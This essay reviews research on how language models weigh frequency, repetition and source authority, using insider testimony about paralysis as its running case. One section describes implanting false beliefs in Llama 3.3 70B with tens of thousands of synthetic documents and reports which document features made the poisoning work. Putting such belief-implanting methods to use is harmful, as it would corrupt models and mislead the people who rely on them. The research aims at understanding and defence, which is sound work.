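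In one of their small models, 80% of texts are reliable and each fact has 20 possible answers. A predictor that ignores whether a text is reliable can give the right answer for the second fact a probability of only 81%. A predictor that checks the first fact can raise this to about 99% when the first fact is right and should lower it to 5% when it is wrong. Their networks first memorised the individual facts and then, more slowly, learned to tell reliable texts from unreliable ones.

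In this artificial world, "true" means only "frequent in training". That standard could work against insiders, since a text that opens by contradicting the common view of paralysis would look unreliable. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test such cases, but their result is a reason not to assume that a model that detects an unusual speaker will treat that speaker as better informed.

Ordinary words with two senses offer a check on the general pattern. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) studies "may" and "must". For example, "Alex must be at school" can express an obligation or an inference about where Alex is. In mostly written American English, "may" expresses possibility rather than permission 83% of the time, and "must" expresses obligation rather than inference 84% of the time.

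The researchers used a model's internal representation of each word to judge which sense it had assigned. Given isolated sentences, Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, recognised 99% of the uses of "may" for possibility but only 27% of its other uses. For "must", it recognised 98% of obligations and 19% of inferences. When a carefully written preceding sentence made the sense clear, it recognised each of the four senses at least 90% of the time. Very small models trained on about five million words gained much less from the context. Word senses are not opinions, but these results fit what we would expect from the 900/100 example: the model defaults to the more common reading, and a clear context can override it.

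How well models recognise speakers from subtler cues is less certain. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats it as well established that language models can infer an author's characteristics from text. But in its own case study, of only three written answers, six leading models misjudged an author's age. A model could likewise group a paralysed writer with the wrong speakers if the writer's style doesn't match its predictions.

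### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Frequency matching treats true and false claims alike. Models might still favour the truth if correct answers follow a rule and mistakes do not, because a model can use a rule to predict new cases. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematics with both right and wrong solutions.

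In the main set of training texts, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In some sets, the errors were random, so the last step of 3(2x + 5) − 4x might come out as 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In others, the errors followed a coherent false rule for every problem of a type, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Both kinds of error were as frequent as the correct solutions.

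Researchers usually test such models with pairs, asking whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. This score is misleading when an error can take several forms. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half equally among ten possible wrong ones. The correct answer has 50% and each wrong answer has 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison, although the model has no preference between right and wrong. Krestnikov instead added up the probability of every wrong answer that the error generator could produce and calculated

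share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false))

A model that only matches frequencies has a share of 50%, however many forms the error can take.

The choice of score changes the conclusion. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer beat a single random error in 87.4% of pairs, but its share against all possible errors was 59.0%. In another experiment, moving from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, while the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the study presented the pairwise increase as evidence that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress, but Krestnikov withdrew that claim after the share showed no similar increase.

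| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

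The two halves of the table come from different tests. The four smallest models were tested on problems from their training set. The larger models had a different design and were trained on a bigger set, in which each solution was equally likely to be right or wrong. They were tested on new problems.

Small models spread probability over answers that never occurred in training, so their low figures against random errors do not mean that they preferred mistakes. Even with no wrong solutions in its training text, a 3.5-million-parameter model put more than a third of its probability on wrong answers in a related test. The figures for coherent rules are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares for the four smallest models were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

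So training gave the truth a modest advantage over scattered errors, but none over most coherent ones. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication of a calculation. It left the correct answer with 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Consistency alone therefore does not determine whether a false rule will do as well as the correct one.

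A further experiment tested predictability more directly. Each problem again had about 17 possible wrong answers on average, but now the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of them the training text contained, a pattern a model could learn. The correct answer's share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% for models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, compared with 54.5% to 56.8% when the error was chosen at random. When the choice depended on two or three digits, a pattern the models learned less well, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

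At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% against the wrong answer that the false pattern selected, so the results do not show that these models came to prefer the pattern. Much of the remaining probability lay on other wrong answers, which may mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic. The training sets with random and learnable errors also contained different problems, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

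Correct solutions kept their modest advantage over random errors even when outnumbered. With two errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 44.9%, compared with the 33.3% expected from matching frequencies. With four errors for every correct solution, it gave the correct answer 36.1%, compared with an expected 20%. Differences in length explained part of the gap, but with solutions of equal length the model still exceeded the expected figure by 7.6 percentage points at two errors per correct solution and 11.4 at four.

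Consistent errors had a different effect. When a single false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, a 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% of pairs when the rule supplied 80% of the solutions. The pairwise score is fair here because the rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of real and altered text showed no preference for the real version.

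These results support an inference about disability that Krestnikov did not test. Healthy people commonly underestimate how well people adapt to disability, and their misjudgement is easy to predict from the name of the condition. It therefore resembles a coherent false rule more than a set of random errors, and training probably preserves it at roughly its frequency in the data. Training is more likely to filter out the errors in a medical statistic that different websites misreport in different ways.

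Variety can also put accurate testimony at a disadvantage. In the 900/100 example, a clear insider cue leaves "bad" with 20%. Suppose the other 80% is divided equally among "good", "busy", "ordinary", "full" and "fine", at 16% each. Software that always picks the most probable word would write "bad", although four insiders in five said something else. In pairwise tests, the same splitting makes the correct answer look stronger than it is.

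### The effect of repetition on a single association

Krestnikov's experiments varied the form of the errors more than their number. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied frequency in small steps and measured the effect on existing models. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 short training sentences about each person. Some of these sentences linked the person to one of two invented institutions.

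At the lowest dose, each person in a pair (here called Ana and Ben) appeared with each institution (Farrow and Brook) in two sentences. At the highest, Ana appeared with Farrow in 28 sentences and with Brook in two, and the counts for Ben were reversed. Sentences stating neutral facts kept each person's total the same across doses. The researchers trained only the last four blocks of layers and the final normalisation layer of each model, and restarted from the original model for every dose.

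The test gave the model short biographies of Ana and Ben and asked which of them fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so only the other facts showed that the answer was Ana. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured Ben's name over Ana's when the institution was Brook, and subtracted the same measure when it was Farrow. A positive difference meant that repetition in training made the model favour the person it had seen more often with the institution.

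| Model | Difference at equal exposure | Difference at the highest dose | Slope across five doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The figures are differences in log-likelihood per token. At the highest dose, mentioning Brook instead of Farrow multiplied the likelihood of Ben's name relative to Ana's by about 1.8 per token in Ministral, but by only 1.07 in Llama. The slope was positive in all nine runs, three for each model. The effect of frequency was therefore consistent in direction, but its size differed tenfold between models of similar scale.

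The design supports a causal claim because only the training frequencies changed between doses. The experiment also shows that repetition can influence a model even when the prompt already contains the information needed to answer. The published scores measure a shift in preference, not how often the model's answer changed, so a positive slope doesn't mean the model chose Ben. The experiment also only trained a few layers further, which is a much smaller intervention than pretraining on the web.

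### From sums and invented people to disputed views

Neither set of experiments contains a disagreement between perspectives. A sum has one right answer, which anyone can work out from the problem. Models favour correct solutions over random errors because they can learn the rule that produces the correct ones. They have no comparable rule for working out whether a particular paralysed person enjoys life, so there is no reason to expect insider testimony to get the same nine-point advantage when it is as frequent as the opposing view.

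The sentences about Ana and Ben don't contradict each other, since a person can have links to two institutions. They test how repetition strengthens an association, which is relevant to pairing "quadriplegia" with "tragedy", but they don't test what happens when someone denies that the pairing is apt. The experiments also don't distinguish between speakers. A false derivation looks as authoritative as a correct one, and none of the sentences about Ana come from her. The experiments can therefore show the effects of frequency and consistency when authority is equal, but not how much weight a model would give authority when it conflicts with them.

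Political opinion is closer to the case of disability, because people dispute it and no calculation can settle the dispute. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the positions of three model families with those in samples of their training text, on eight issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data for several stages of training, the correlation was already 0.92 between the pretrained model and its main pretraining data. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

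Frequency matching would produce this result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the high correlations suggest. Each correlation rests on eight points, and another language model classified the documents' positions. The pretraining datasets were also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's positions would probably correlate with a dataset it had never seen. Ceron and colleagues state that their results do not establish causation. They also did not separate the number of documents that take a position from the standing of their writers. If the more common position also came from more respected sources, a model that followed authority could produce the same correlation as one that followed frequency.

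## Training experiments that vary who appears to be speaking

Experimenters can separate frequency from authority by writing the same number of texts for each of two conflicting claims and changing only who appears to have written them. Two 2024 studies took roughly this approach with models that are small by current standards, and both found that some sources influenced a model more than others. A 2025 study of a much larger model found that the names of respected people and institutions made no difference.

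The sources in these studies are newspapers, novels, random strings of letters and fictitious professors. None of the studies involves disability or first-hand knowledge, but they are relevant to insider testimony because they suggest how a model comes to trust one source more than another. Here, a model "trusts" a source more if training on that source's text changes its answers more.

### Formal and informal writing

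Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two sets of facts that disagreed on birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 50 biography templates in each of several styles. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first set of facts, and five in another style gave the second. For example, one set might appear in biographies that read like newspaper profiles, and the other in biographies that began "Once upon a time".

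The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short sentences stating each version. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the first style's version the higher probability. Both versions were equally common, so a model influenced only by frequency would score about 50%. Pairwise scores can mislead when an error takes many forms, but here each style supplied a single version.

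| Styles compared | Preference for the first, plain test sentences | Preference for the first, novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% | 49.3% |

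The model preferred both formal styles to both informal ones, with almost no preference within either group. It also preferred correct spelling to poor spelling, by 59.5% to 40.5%. Novel-style test sentences didn't increase its preference for the novel-style biographies, so it was not simply favouring whichever text most resembled the test.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of fact. With plain test sentences, the preference for newspapers over novels was 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. With novel-style sentences, it fell to 57.0% for birth dates and rose to 83.5% for subjects of study. The overall preference for formal text looks dependable, but the score for any one kind of fact depends heavily on how the test is worded.

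Other models also preferred newspapers over social media. In the Pythia family, this preference grew with model size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. In two Chinese models trained on translated biographies, it was 57.2% and 60.1%.

If this result carried over to writing about disability, outsider commentary would often have an advantage unrelated to its accuracy, because hospital leaflets and newspaper features are formal, while much insider testimony is in blogs and forum posts. But style is an unreliable guide to who is speaking, since a paralysed journalist writes newspaper prose and many outsiders post on social media.

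The result may have nothing to do with credibility. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting facts, it learned the formal biographies faster and more accurately. Newspaper prose may simply present a birth date in a way that is easier to learn.

### Reputations that depend on other texts

Li and colleagues investigated where such preferences might come from by building up reputations for invented newspapers. They split the newspapers into two groups, A and B, and began each biography with "According to" and a newspaper's name. They then divided the invented people into two sets.

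People in the first set each had a biography from an A newspaper and a conflicting one from a B newspaper. They also had extra biographies, neutrally worded and unsourced, of which m agreed with A and n with B. The support ratio, m:n, determined how often the rest of the training text agreed with each group of newspapers. People in the second set had only one biography from A and one from B.

The researchers trained the model on both sets together but measured its preference only on the second. In that set, the two versions appeared equally often, so any preference had to come from the newspapers' record on other people. At a ratio of 5:5, the score was close to 50%. As the ratio shifted towards A, the model increasingly favoured A's version for all five kinds of fact. At 9:1, the preference grew during training and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

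The model could also use subtler cues. In another version, every biography cited the same publication, "Global News", and A and B differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. The model again came to favour the group that other texts supported.

Li and colleagues then used supporting texts to change the preference for formal style. Without such texts, the model clearly favoured newspaper style over novel style. When equal numbers of supporting texts agreed with the newspaper and novel versions, the score was close to 50%. When the ratio was nine to one for the novel version, the model favoured that version, including for people with no supporting texts.

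This reversal is evidence against formal prose being easier to learn, since the model should then have preferred it at least slightly when support was balanced. It also shows that agreement with other texts can create, remove and reverse a preference during fine-tuning. The researchers did not repeat the experiment in pretraining, so it is unclear whether the original preference for newspapers arose in the same way.

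*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether a source's record changes how a model later learns from that source. In implicit meta-learning, a model learns through ordinary training which kinds of text are worth learning from, and then learns more from later text of those kinds.

Their main experiment fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. The training texts contained facts about 4,000 famous people, with most of their names replaced by meaningless aliases. Some texts were questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Others were definitions linking an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters.

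In the first stage, definitions with one tag always matched the answers about the alias they defined, and definitions with the other tag never did. An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about "abc" described someone else. The definitions and the questions were separate texts, so the model had to connect information across them to learn which tag was reliable.

The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and people the model had not met in the first stage. It had no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Afterwards, the model still answered questions about aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs with new random strings as tags, which rules out any meaning the tags might have had before the experiment as the cause.

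In a more direct test, the researchers asked the model for the name behind each alias. Accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between the two tags was larger. This test also showed that the model had learned definitions with a third, previously unseen tag better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages into one. The two-stage experiment is therefore good evidence that a good record gives a source more weight than a bad one, but weaker evidence that a good record gives it more weight than no record.

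The effect first became noticeable in the Pythia models at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Larger models may have done better partly because the task requires knowing facts about famous people, such as that Socrates did not live in Britain. The effect also appeared in LLaMA-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. Results for T5, which has a different design, were much less clear. A small network trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak effect, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text.

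In a further experiment, more relevant to minority testimony, some definitions with the reliable tag were wrong and some with the unreliable tag were right. When the tags were correct for only half the aliases, they made no difference, and the model learned definitions that fitted the answers better than those that didn't. When the tags were correct 95% of the time, the model learned wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than right definitions with the unreliable tag, so a source's general reputation outweighed the evidence about the particular case.

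### How a reputation could change learning

The simplest explanation is that the first stage taught the model to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description helpful but say it doesn't fully explain the result, because nothing in the second stage required the model to apply those meanings to what it learned.

The model may instead store all the definitions and ignore the unreliable ones when it answers. If so, information about the tag should be present inside the model when it gets a question about an alias. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect this information, but it failed for definitions in the usual word order. This result is inconclusive, because the information could exist in a form too complex for a simple classifier.

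The researchers' preferred explanation is that the first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also moves it towards the right answers about that alias. Each training step changes the model's parameters in a direction, the gradient, that improves its prediction of the current text. Before the second stage, the gradients for new definitions matched the gradients for the corresponding questions more closely when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one.

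The theory also predicts a weaker effect when each training step averages over more texts. The effect did weaken, and it practically disappeared when each step used almost the entire training set. But the model's accuracy on everything else fell as well, so this only partly supports the theory.

If the gradient explanation is right, a source's reputation affects how much the model learns from a text, rather than being stored with the claim as a label that can be revised later. If a model had learned little from disabled people's blogs, a user could not recover their content by asking the model to take blogs seriously.

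Word order also matters. When the tag came after both the alias and the name, the effect disappeared in the direct test and weakened in the other. Similarly, when Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. These models process text from left to right, so a source named at the end cannot influence how they predict the claims before it. Even if a model gives weight to the fact that a writer is paralysed, it may therefore give little when the writer mentions this only in the last paragraph.

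### Well-known names with no measurable effect

If models learn more from trusted sources, it should be easier to teach them a false claim when respected institutions support it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a study of how deeply a model can absorb false facts. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, that treated the claim as true. They included news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture. This assistant model has ten times as many parameters as the LLaMA model in Li and colleagues' experiments.

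To vary credibility, the researchers had another model, Claude, revise the finished documents in four ways while changing as little else as possible:

- replacing fictitious people and institutions with well-known, credible ones
- replacing them with believable fictitious ones
- removing every affiliation and other marker of credibility
- replacing technical language with everyday language.

The first three versions were equally effective at making the model accept the false claim. Everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, especially one that gave the model highly technical descriptions. The researchers are cautious about this result because rewriting the language changed the documents more than swapping names did, and often made them more generic.

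Other features of the documents had much larger effects. In a separate test, the researchers started with documents that contradicted the background story, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents consistent or more direct about the claim substantially increased acceptance. Making them more realistic helped much less.

Acceptance of a claim also depended on the number of documents, and typically began at between 2,000 and 10,000. Plausible claims were well established by 10,000, while acceptance of claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, kept rising with more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set, if the total amount of training stayed the same. For one implausible claim, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced acceptance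 from 80% to 50%.

The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Greater variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's equipment costs.

Across 24 false claims, the probability the model gave to the false version before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

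Outsider commentary on paralysis probably has most of the features that worked in this study. It is plentiful, appears in many kinds of text, and has a consistent message that most readers find plausible. This evidence suggests that changing the named source from an unknown blogger to a famous hospital would matter less than how many texts agree and how plainly they say so. This prediction extrapolates from claims about ovens and gravity to a disputed judgement about people's lives.

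### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could account for the conflicting results.

| What marked the source | Did the texts support rival claims? | Did other training texts support one source? | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal style | Yes | No | Moderate preference for formal text |
| Invented newspaper names | Yes | Yes | Preference grew with support |
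| Random tags | Yes, in the first stage | Yes, in the first stage | Small preference for the reliable tag |
| Names of real or fictitious people and institutions | No | No | None found |

The most natural explanation is that a source needs a track record before a model gives it more weight. The invented newspapers and random tags acquired one during the experiment, because other training texts agreed with some sources and contradicted others. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect this way and cites a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues for the same pattern. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every document about a claim supported it, so the model had no chance to learn that one institution was right more often than another.

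A track record within the experiment cannot be the whole explanation. LLaMA-2 preferred newspaper style before Li and colleagues gave it any evidence about newspapers, so the preference must have come from pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used the names of well-known universities and government agencies, which also have a track record in pretraining data. If reputations from pretraining carried over to new claims as easily as style preferences did, those names should have had some effect.

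Models can probably also tell which institutions are credible. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 models favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals when a prompt contained conflicting claims. A model may be able to use a source's standing when it compares two claims side by side but not when it learns from one document at a time.

Competition between claims may be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues trained a single model on two versions of each biography, so the two versions competed. Slocum and colleagues trained separate models on each version of the documents and compared the results. The false claim contradicted what the model already knew, but no credible source in the new documents disagreed with a less credible one. A tendency to favour credible sources might have little effect when the new documents don't conflict with each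 other.

The number of documents could also have hidden an effect of source quality. If 40,000 documents are more than enough to make a model accept a plausible claim, better sources cannot add much. A test with 2,000 documents, where acceptance is only beginning to appear, would be more sensitive. This explanation works less well for the implausible claims, because acceptance of those could still have risen.

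Finally, Li and colleagues changed the wording of the entire text or put the source in its opening words, whereas Slocum and colleagues mostly changed names that could occur anywhere in a document. Their one revision that changed the wording throughout, from technical to everyday language, reduced acceptance somewhat. Both studies may therefore indicate that models respond more to how a text is written than to the names in it.

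Model size does not explain the difference. Both 2024 studies found stronger effects in larger models, so a model with 70 billion parameters would be expected to show a clear effect. To decide between the other explanations, researchers would need to give Llama 3.3 conflicting documents from sources with good and bad records, and vary the number of documents. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that models can learn to favour a source that other texts support, but do not reliably learn more from a document because it carries a respected name.

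### When agreement stands in for accuracy

In these experiments, a reliable source is one that the rest of the training text agrees with. The newspapers in group A were invented and had no access to the facts. The model favoured them because more unsourced biographies matched theirs. Authority learned this way is an indirect form of majority agreement, since it depends on how often a source has agreed with other texts instead of how many texts support the present claim.

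This suggests a problem for insider testimony, although no experiment has tested it. If a model learns trust from agreement, it could learn that a truthful minority source is unreliable. In the earlier example of 900 outsider texts and 100 insider texts, 90% of the outsiders' texts and 20% of the insiders' called life with quadriplegia bad, or 83% overall. The average agreement of each group with the whole collection is

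- Outsiders: 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 17% = 76.4%
- Insiders: 0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 17% = 30.2%

If a model weighted sources by how much they agree with others, it would give outsiders far more weight on this subject, even if the insiders were describing their lives accurately. Insiders would then have less influence both because they wrote fewer texts and because the model learned less from each one. Krestnikov's finding that training does not filter out most consistent errors adds to the concern, because a mistake that most outsiders share would increase the weight given to every source that repeats it.

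Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that common misunderstandings and biases widespread in society could appear reliable to a model because so much other text supports them. Their experiment with imperfect tags suggests how this could affect an individual claim. Once the model had learned to distrust a tag, it learned less from that tag's definitions even when they were right.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that models learn to recognise groups of sources that tend to be truthful and share other features, such as a formal style. They call the character that such a group shares a persona. A model that recognises this persona in a source can expect the source to be truthful even on subjects it has never seen that source discuss.

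In one experiment, researchers trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic by seven invented speakers. Each of four symbols had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Three speakers used all four symbols. The other four speakers used only three of the symbols during training, and the researchers tested what the networks would predict when these speakers used the fourth.

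In one version of the data, two of the first three speakers were usually right about every symbol and the third was usually wrong, so the truthful speakers formed a recognisable group. The network predicted that a new speaker who had been right about three symbols would also be right about the fourth. In the other version, each of the first three speakers was right about only two symbols, with little overlap between them. The network predicted that the most truthful new speaker would be wrong about the fourth symbol. That speaker's record most resembled that of someone who had been wrong about it.

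So a speaker who was right about other subjects gained credibility on a new one only if they resembled speakers who were right about it. Similarly, a paralysed person who writes accurately about wheelchairs, benefits and infections might gain no credibility on quality of life if the sources most like them in other respects repeat the outsiders' view. The analogy is loose because the network had an explicit symbol for each speaker and only seven speakers to compare.

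Joshi and colleagues also found signs of a general truthful persona in a model trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to questions that often get false ones. Its truthfulness on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on the same amount of general trivia did not have this effect. The researchers caution that superficial patterns may have helped, since "no" is often the right answer to such questions. They also define text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in a field accept. If the relevant experts on paralysis are doctors, accurate insider testimony could count as untruthful under that definition.

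The real disadvantage is probably smaller than the 76% and 30% in the calculation suggest, partly because insiders also write about many subjects on which nobody disagrees with them. Suppose that nine in ten of each group's claims are uncontroversial and agree with 95% of other texts, while the tenth is about whether life is good. The average agreement is then 93.1% for outsiders and 88.5% for insiders. A model that formed one overall judgement of each group would rate them almost equally, but the original gap would remain if it judged them separately on each subject.

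The measured effects of reputation are also modest. Models' preference for formal text averaged about 60% in Li and colleagues' experiments, Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their effect as small, and Slocum and colleagues found no effect for names. If insiders did acquire a poor reputation, it would probably reduce their influence on the model less than having written only a tenth of the texts would.

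Training rewards whatever helps predict other text, which is not quite the same as agreeing with the majority. One paralysed person's account may be a better guide to another's than any amount of outsider commentary. If insiders write in recognisable ways and largely agree with each other, they could form a distinct persona. The model would then predict their view for similar speakers, much as frequency matching implies when a clear cue identifies the speaker, but would not adopt that view when no speaker is specified.

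In the arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read both the true and the false answer from the network's internal state just before it replied. The classifiers recovered each answer at least 79% of the time, whether or not the speaker was usually truthful, and did much worse on an unrelated control answer. The network seemed to compute both answers and then output the one that suited the speaker. This makes it more plausible that a language model might retain the insiders' account of paralysis even if it usually gives the outsiders' one.

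## Prompt experiments that set source against repetition

The training experiments changed the data a model learned from. Other researchers use an already trained model and put conflicting claims in the prompt, each with a source, to see which claim the model's answer agrees with. These experiments test how a trained model treats sources in a prompt, not how much weight each source had in training. A model that sides with a government document in a prompt may still have learned most of its account of paralysis from newspapers or forum posts.

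How a model uses sources matters because many assistants search the web before they answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation: software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. When someone asks about life with quadriplegia, the assistant may draw its answer from a hospital page, a newspaper feature and a paralysed person's blog.

### A ranking of fictional sources

Schuster and colleagues wanted to measure models' preferences for different kinds of source without interference from facts or names the models had already learned. They took 373 fictional entities, including people, buildings and events, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location, to another plausible value. They presented the resulting 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions as plain tables so that writing style would not affect the comparison. They also invented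 the sources, which were government bodies (such as a civil registry), local newspapers, people with common American names, and social media accounts with random usernames.

The 13 models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which newer generations have since replaced. Each prompt contained two conflicting tables and asked the model to choose answer A or B. The researchers used every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option based on its position.

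A model may lean towards one answer even when neither has a source. The researchers therefore measured how much its probability changed when they added the sources:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 55% without sources, and 70% when a government body supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the government on that pair is 15 percentage points. The score for two kinds of source is the average over all pairs, so a score of zero means that naming the sources made no difference on average.

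All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one with none, and 11 of them preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven models also produced the same ranking when they could say that the question couldn't be answered.

Within each kind of source, the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles.

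Insiders usually write as individuals, so this ranking would put them at the bottom. But in the main comparison the prompts gave only a name for each person, and many of the disputed facts were the kind found in official records. A model that sensibly favours a civil registry over a stranger on somebody's date of birth might not favour a health ministry over a paralysed person on what paralysis feels like.

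Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking suits every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that institutions often reproduce inequalities of race and gender. On such matters, they write, "individual marginalized voices can be more credible than the institutional view".

### Repetition without a second source

When a claim becomes more common, usually more sources support it and the reader sees it more often. Schuster and colleagues separated these two changes by setting one government source against social media accounts in three ways.

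| Design | Accounts supporting the claim | Times the claim's table appears | Average shift towards the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, two tables | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two sources, one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One source, repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

The shift is the change in the preference score, in percentage points, from the condition with one account and one table. Every model switched from the government's answer to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account, but the models kept the government's answer when two accounts shared one table.

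The models responded most to a second copy, which should have mattered least because, unlike a second independent source, it is not new evidence. This is repetition bias, the tendency to favour a claim because it is repeated, even when no new source supports it. The second design may understate how models respond to real agreement, since a second name in a table's heading is easy to overlook, but that would not explain the large effect of an exact copy.

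Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. A frozen copy of the original model acted as the teacher and always saw the prompt without repetition. The student saw both versions, and training minimised

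L = 0.2 × D(teacher ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher ‖ student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the analysis of pretraining. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes. The training prompts used newspapers and individual people as sources. The test prompts used government bodies and social media accounts, and also included an instruction to consider credibility.

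When a government source conflicted with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the government source conflicted with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

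This remedy could give an insider's account more weight against several copies of a press release, but it would not help against a single government page. It could also hurt insiders. After training, the model treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts that shared a table, so it might give several paralysed people who independently agreed little more weight than one.

Removing copies before the model reads them is another option. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, inserted claims into real news articles and had two models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, judge whether to accept them. Phi-4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. When the researchers kept only one report from each chain of copies, Phi-4 accepted 9% if the copies were exact, 14% if another model had reworded them, and 34% if the rewording added invented details.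 Removing copies also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 10 in the other. The test for reworded copies detected only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source, so the method would probably remove much less repetition from ordinary news.

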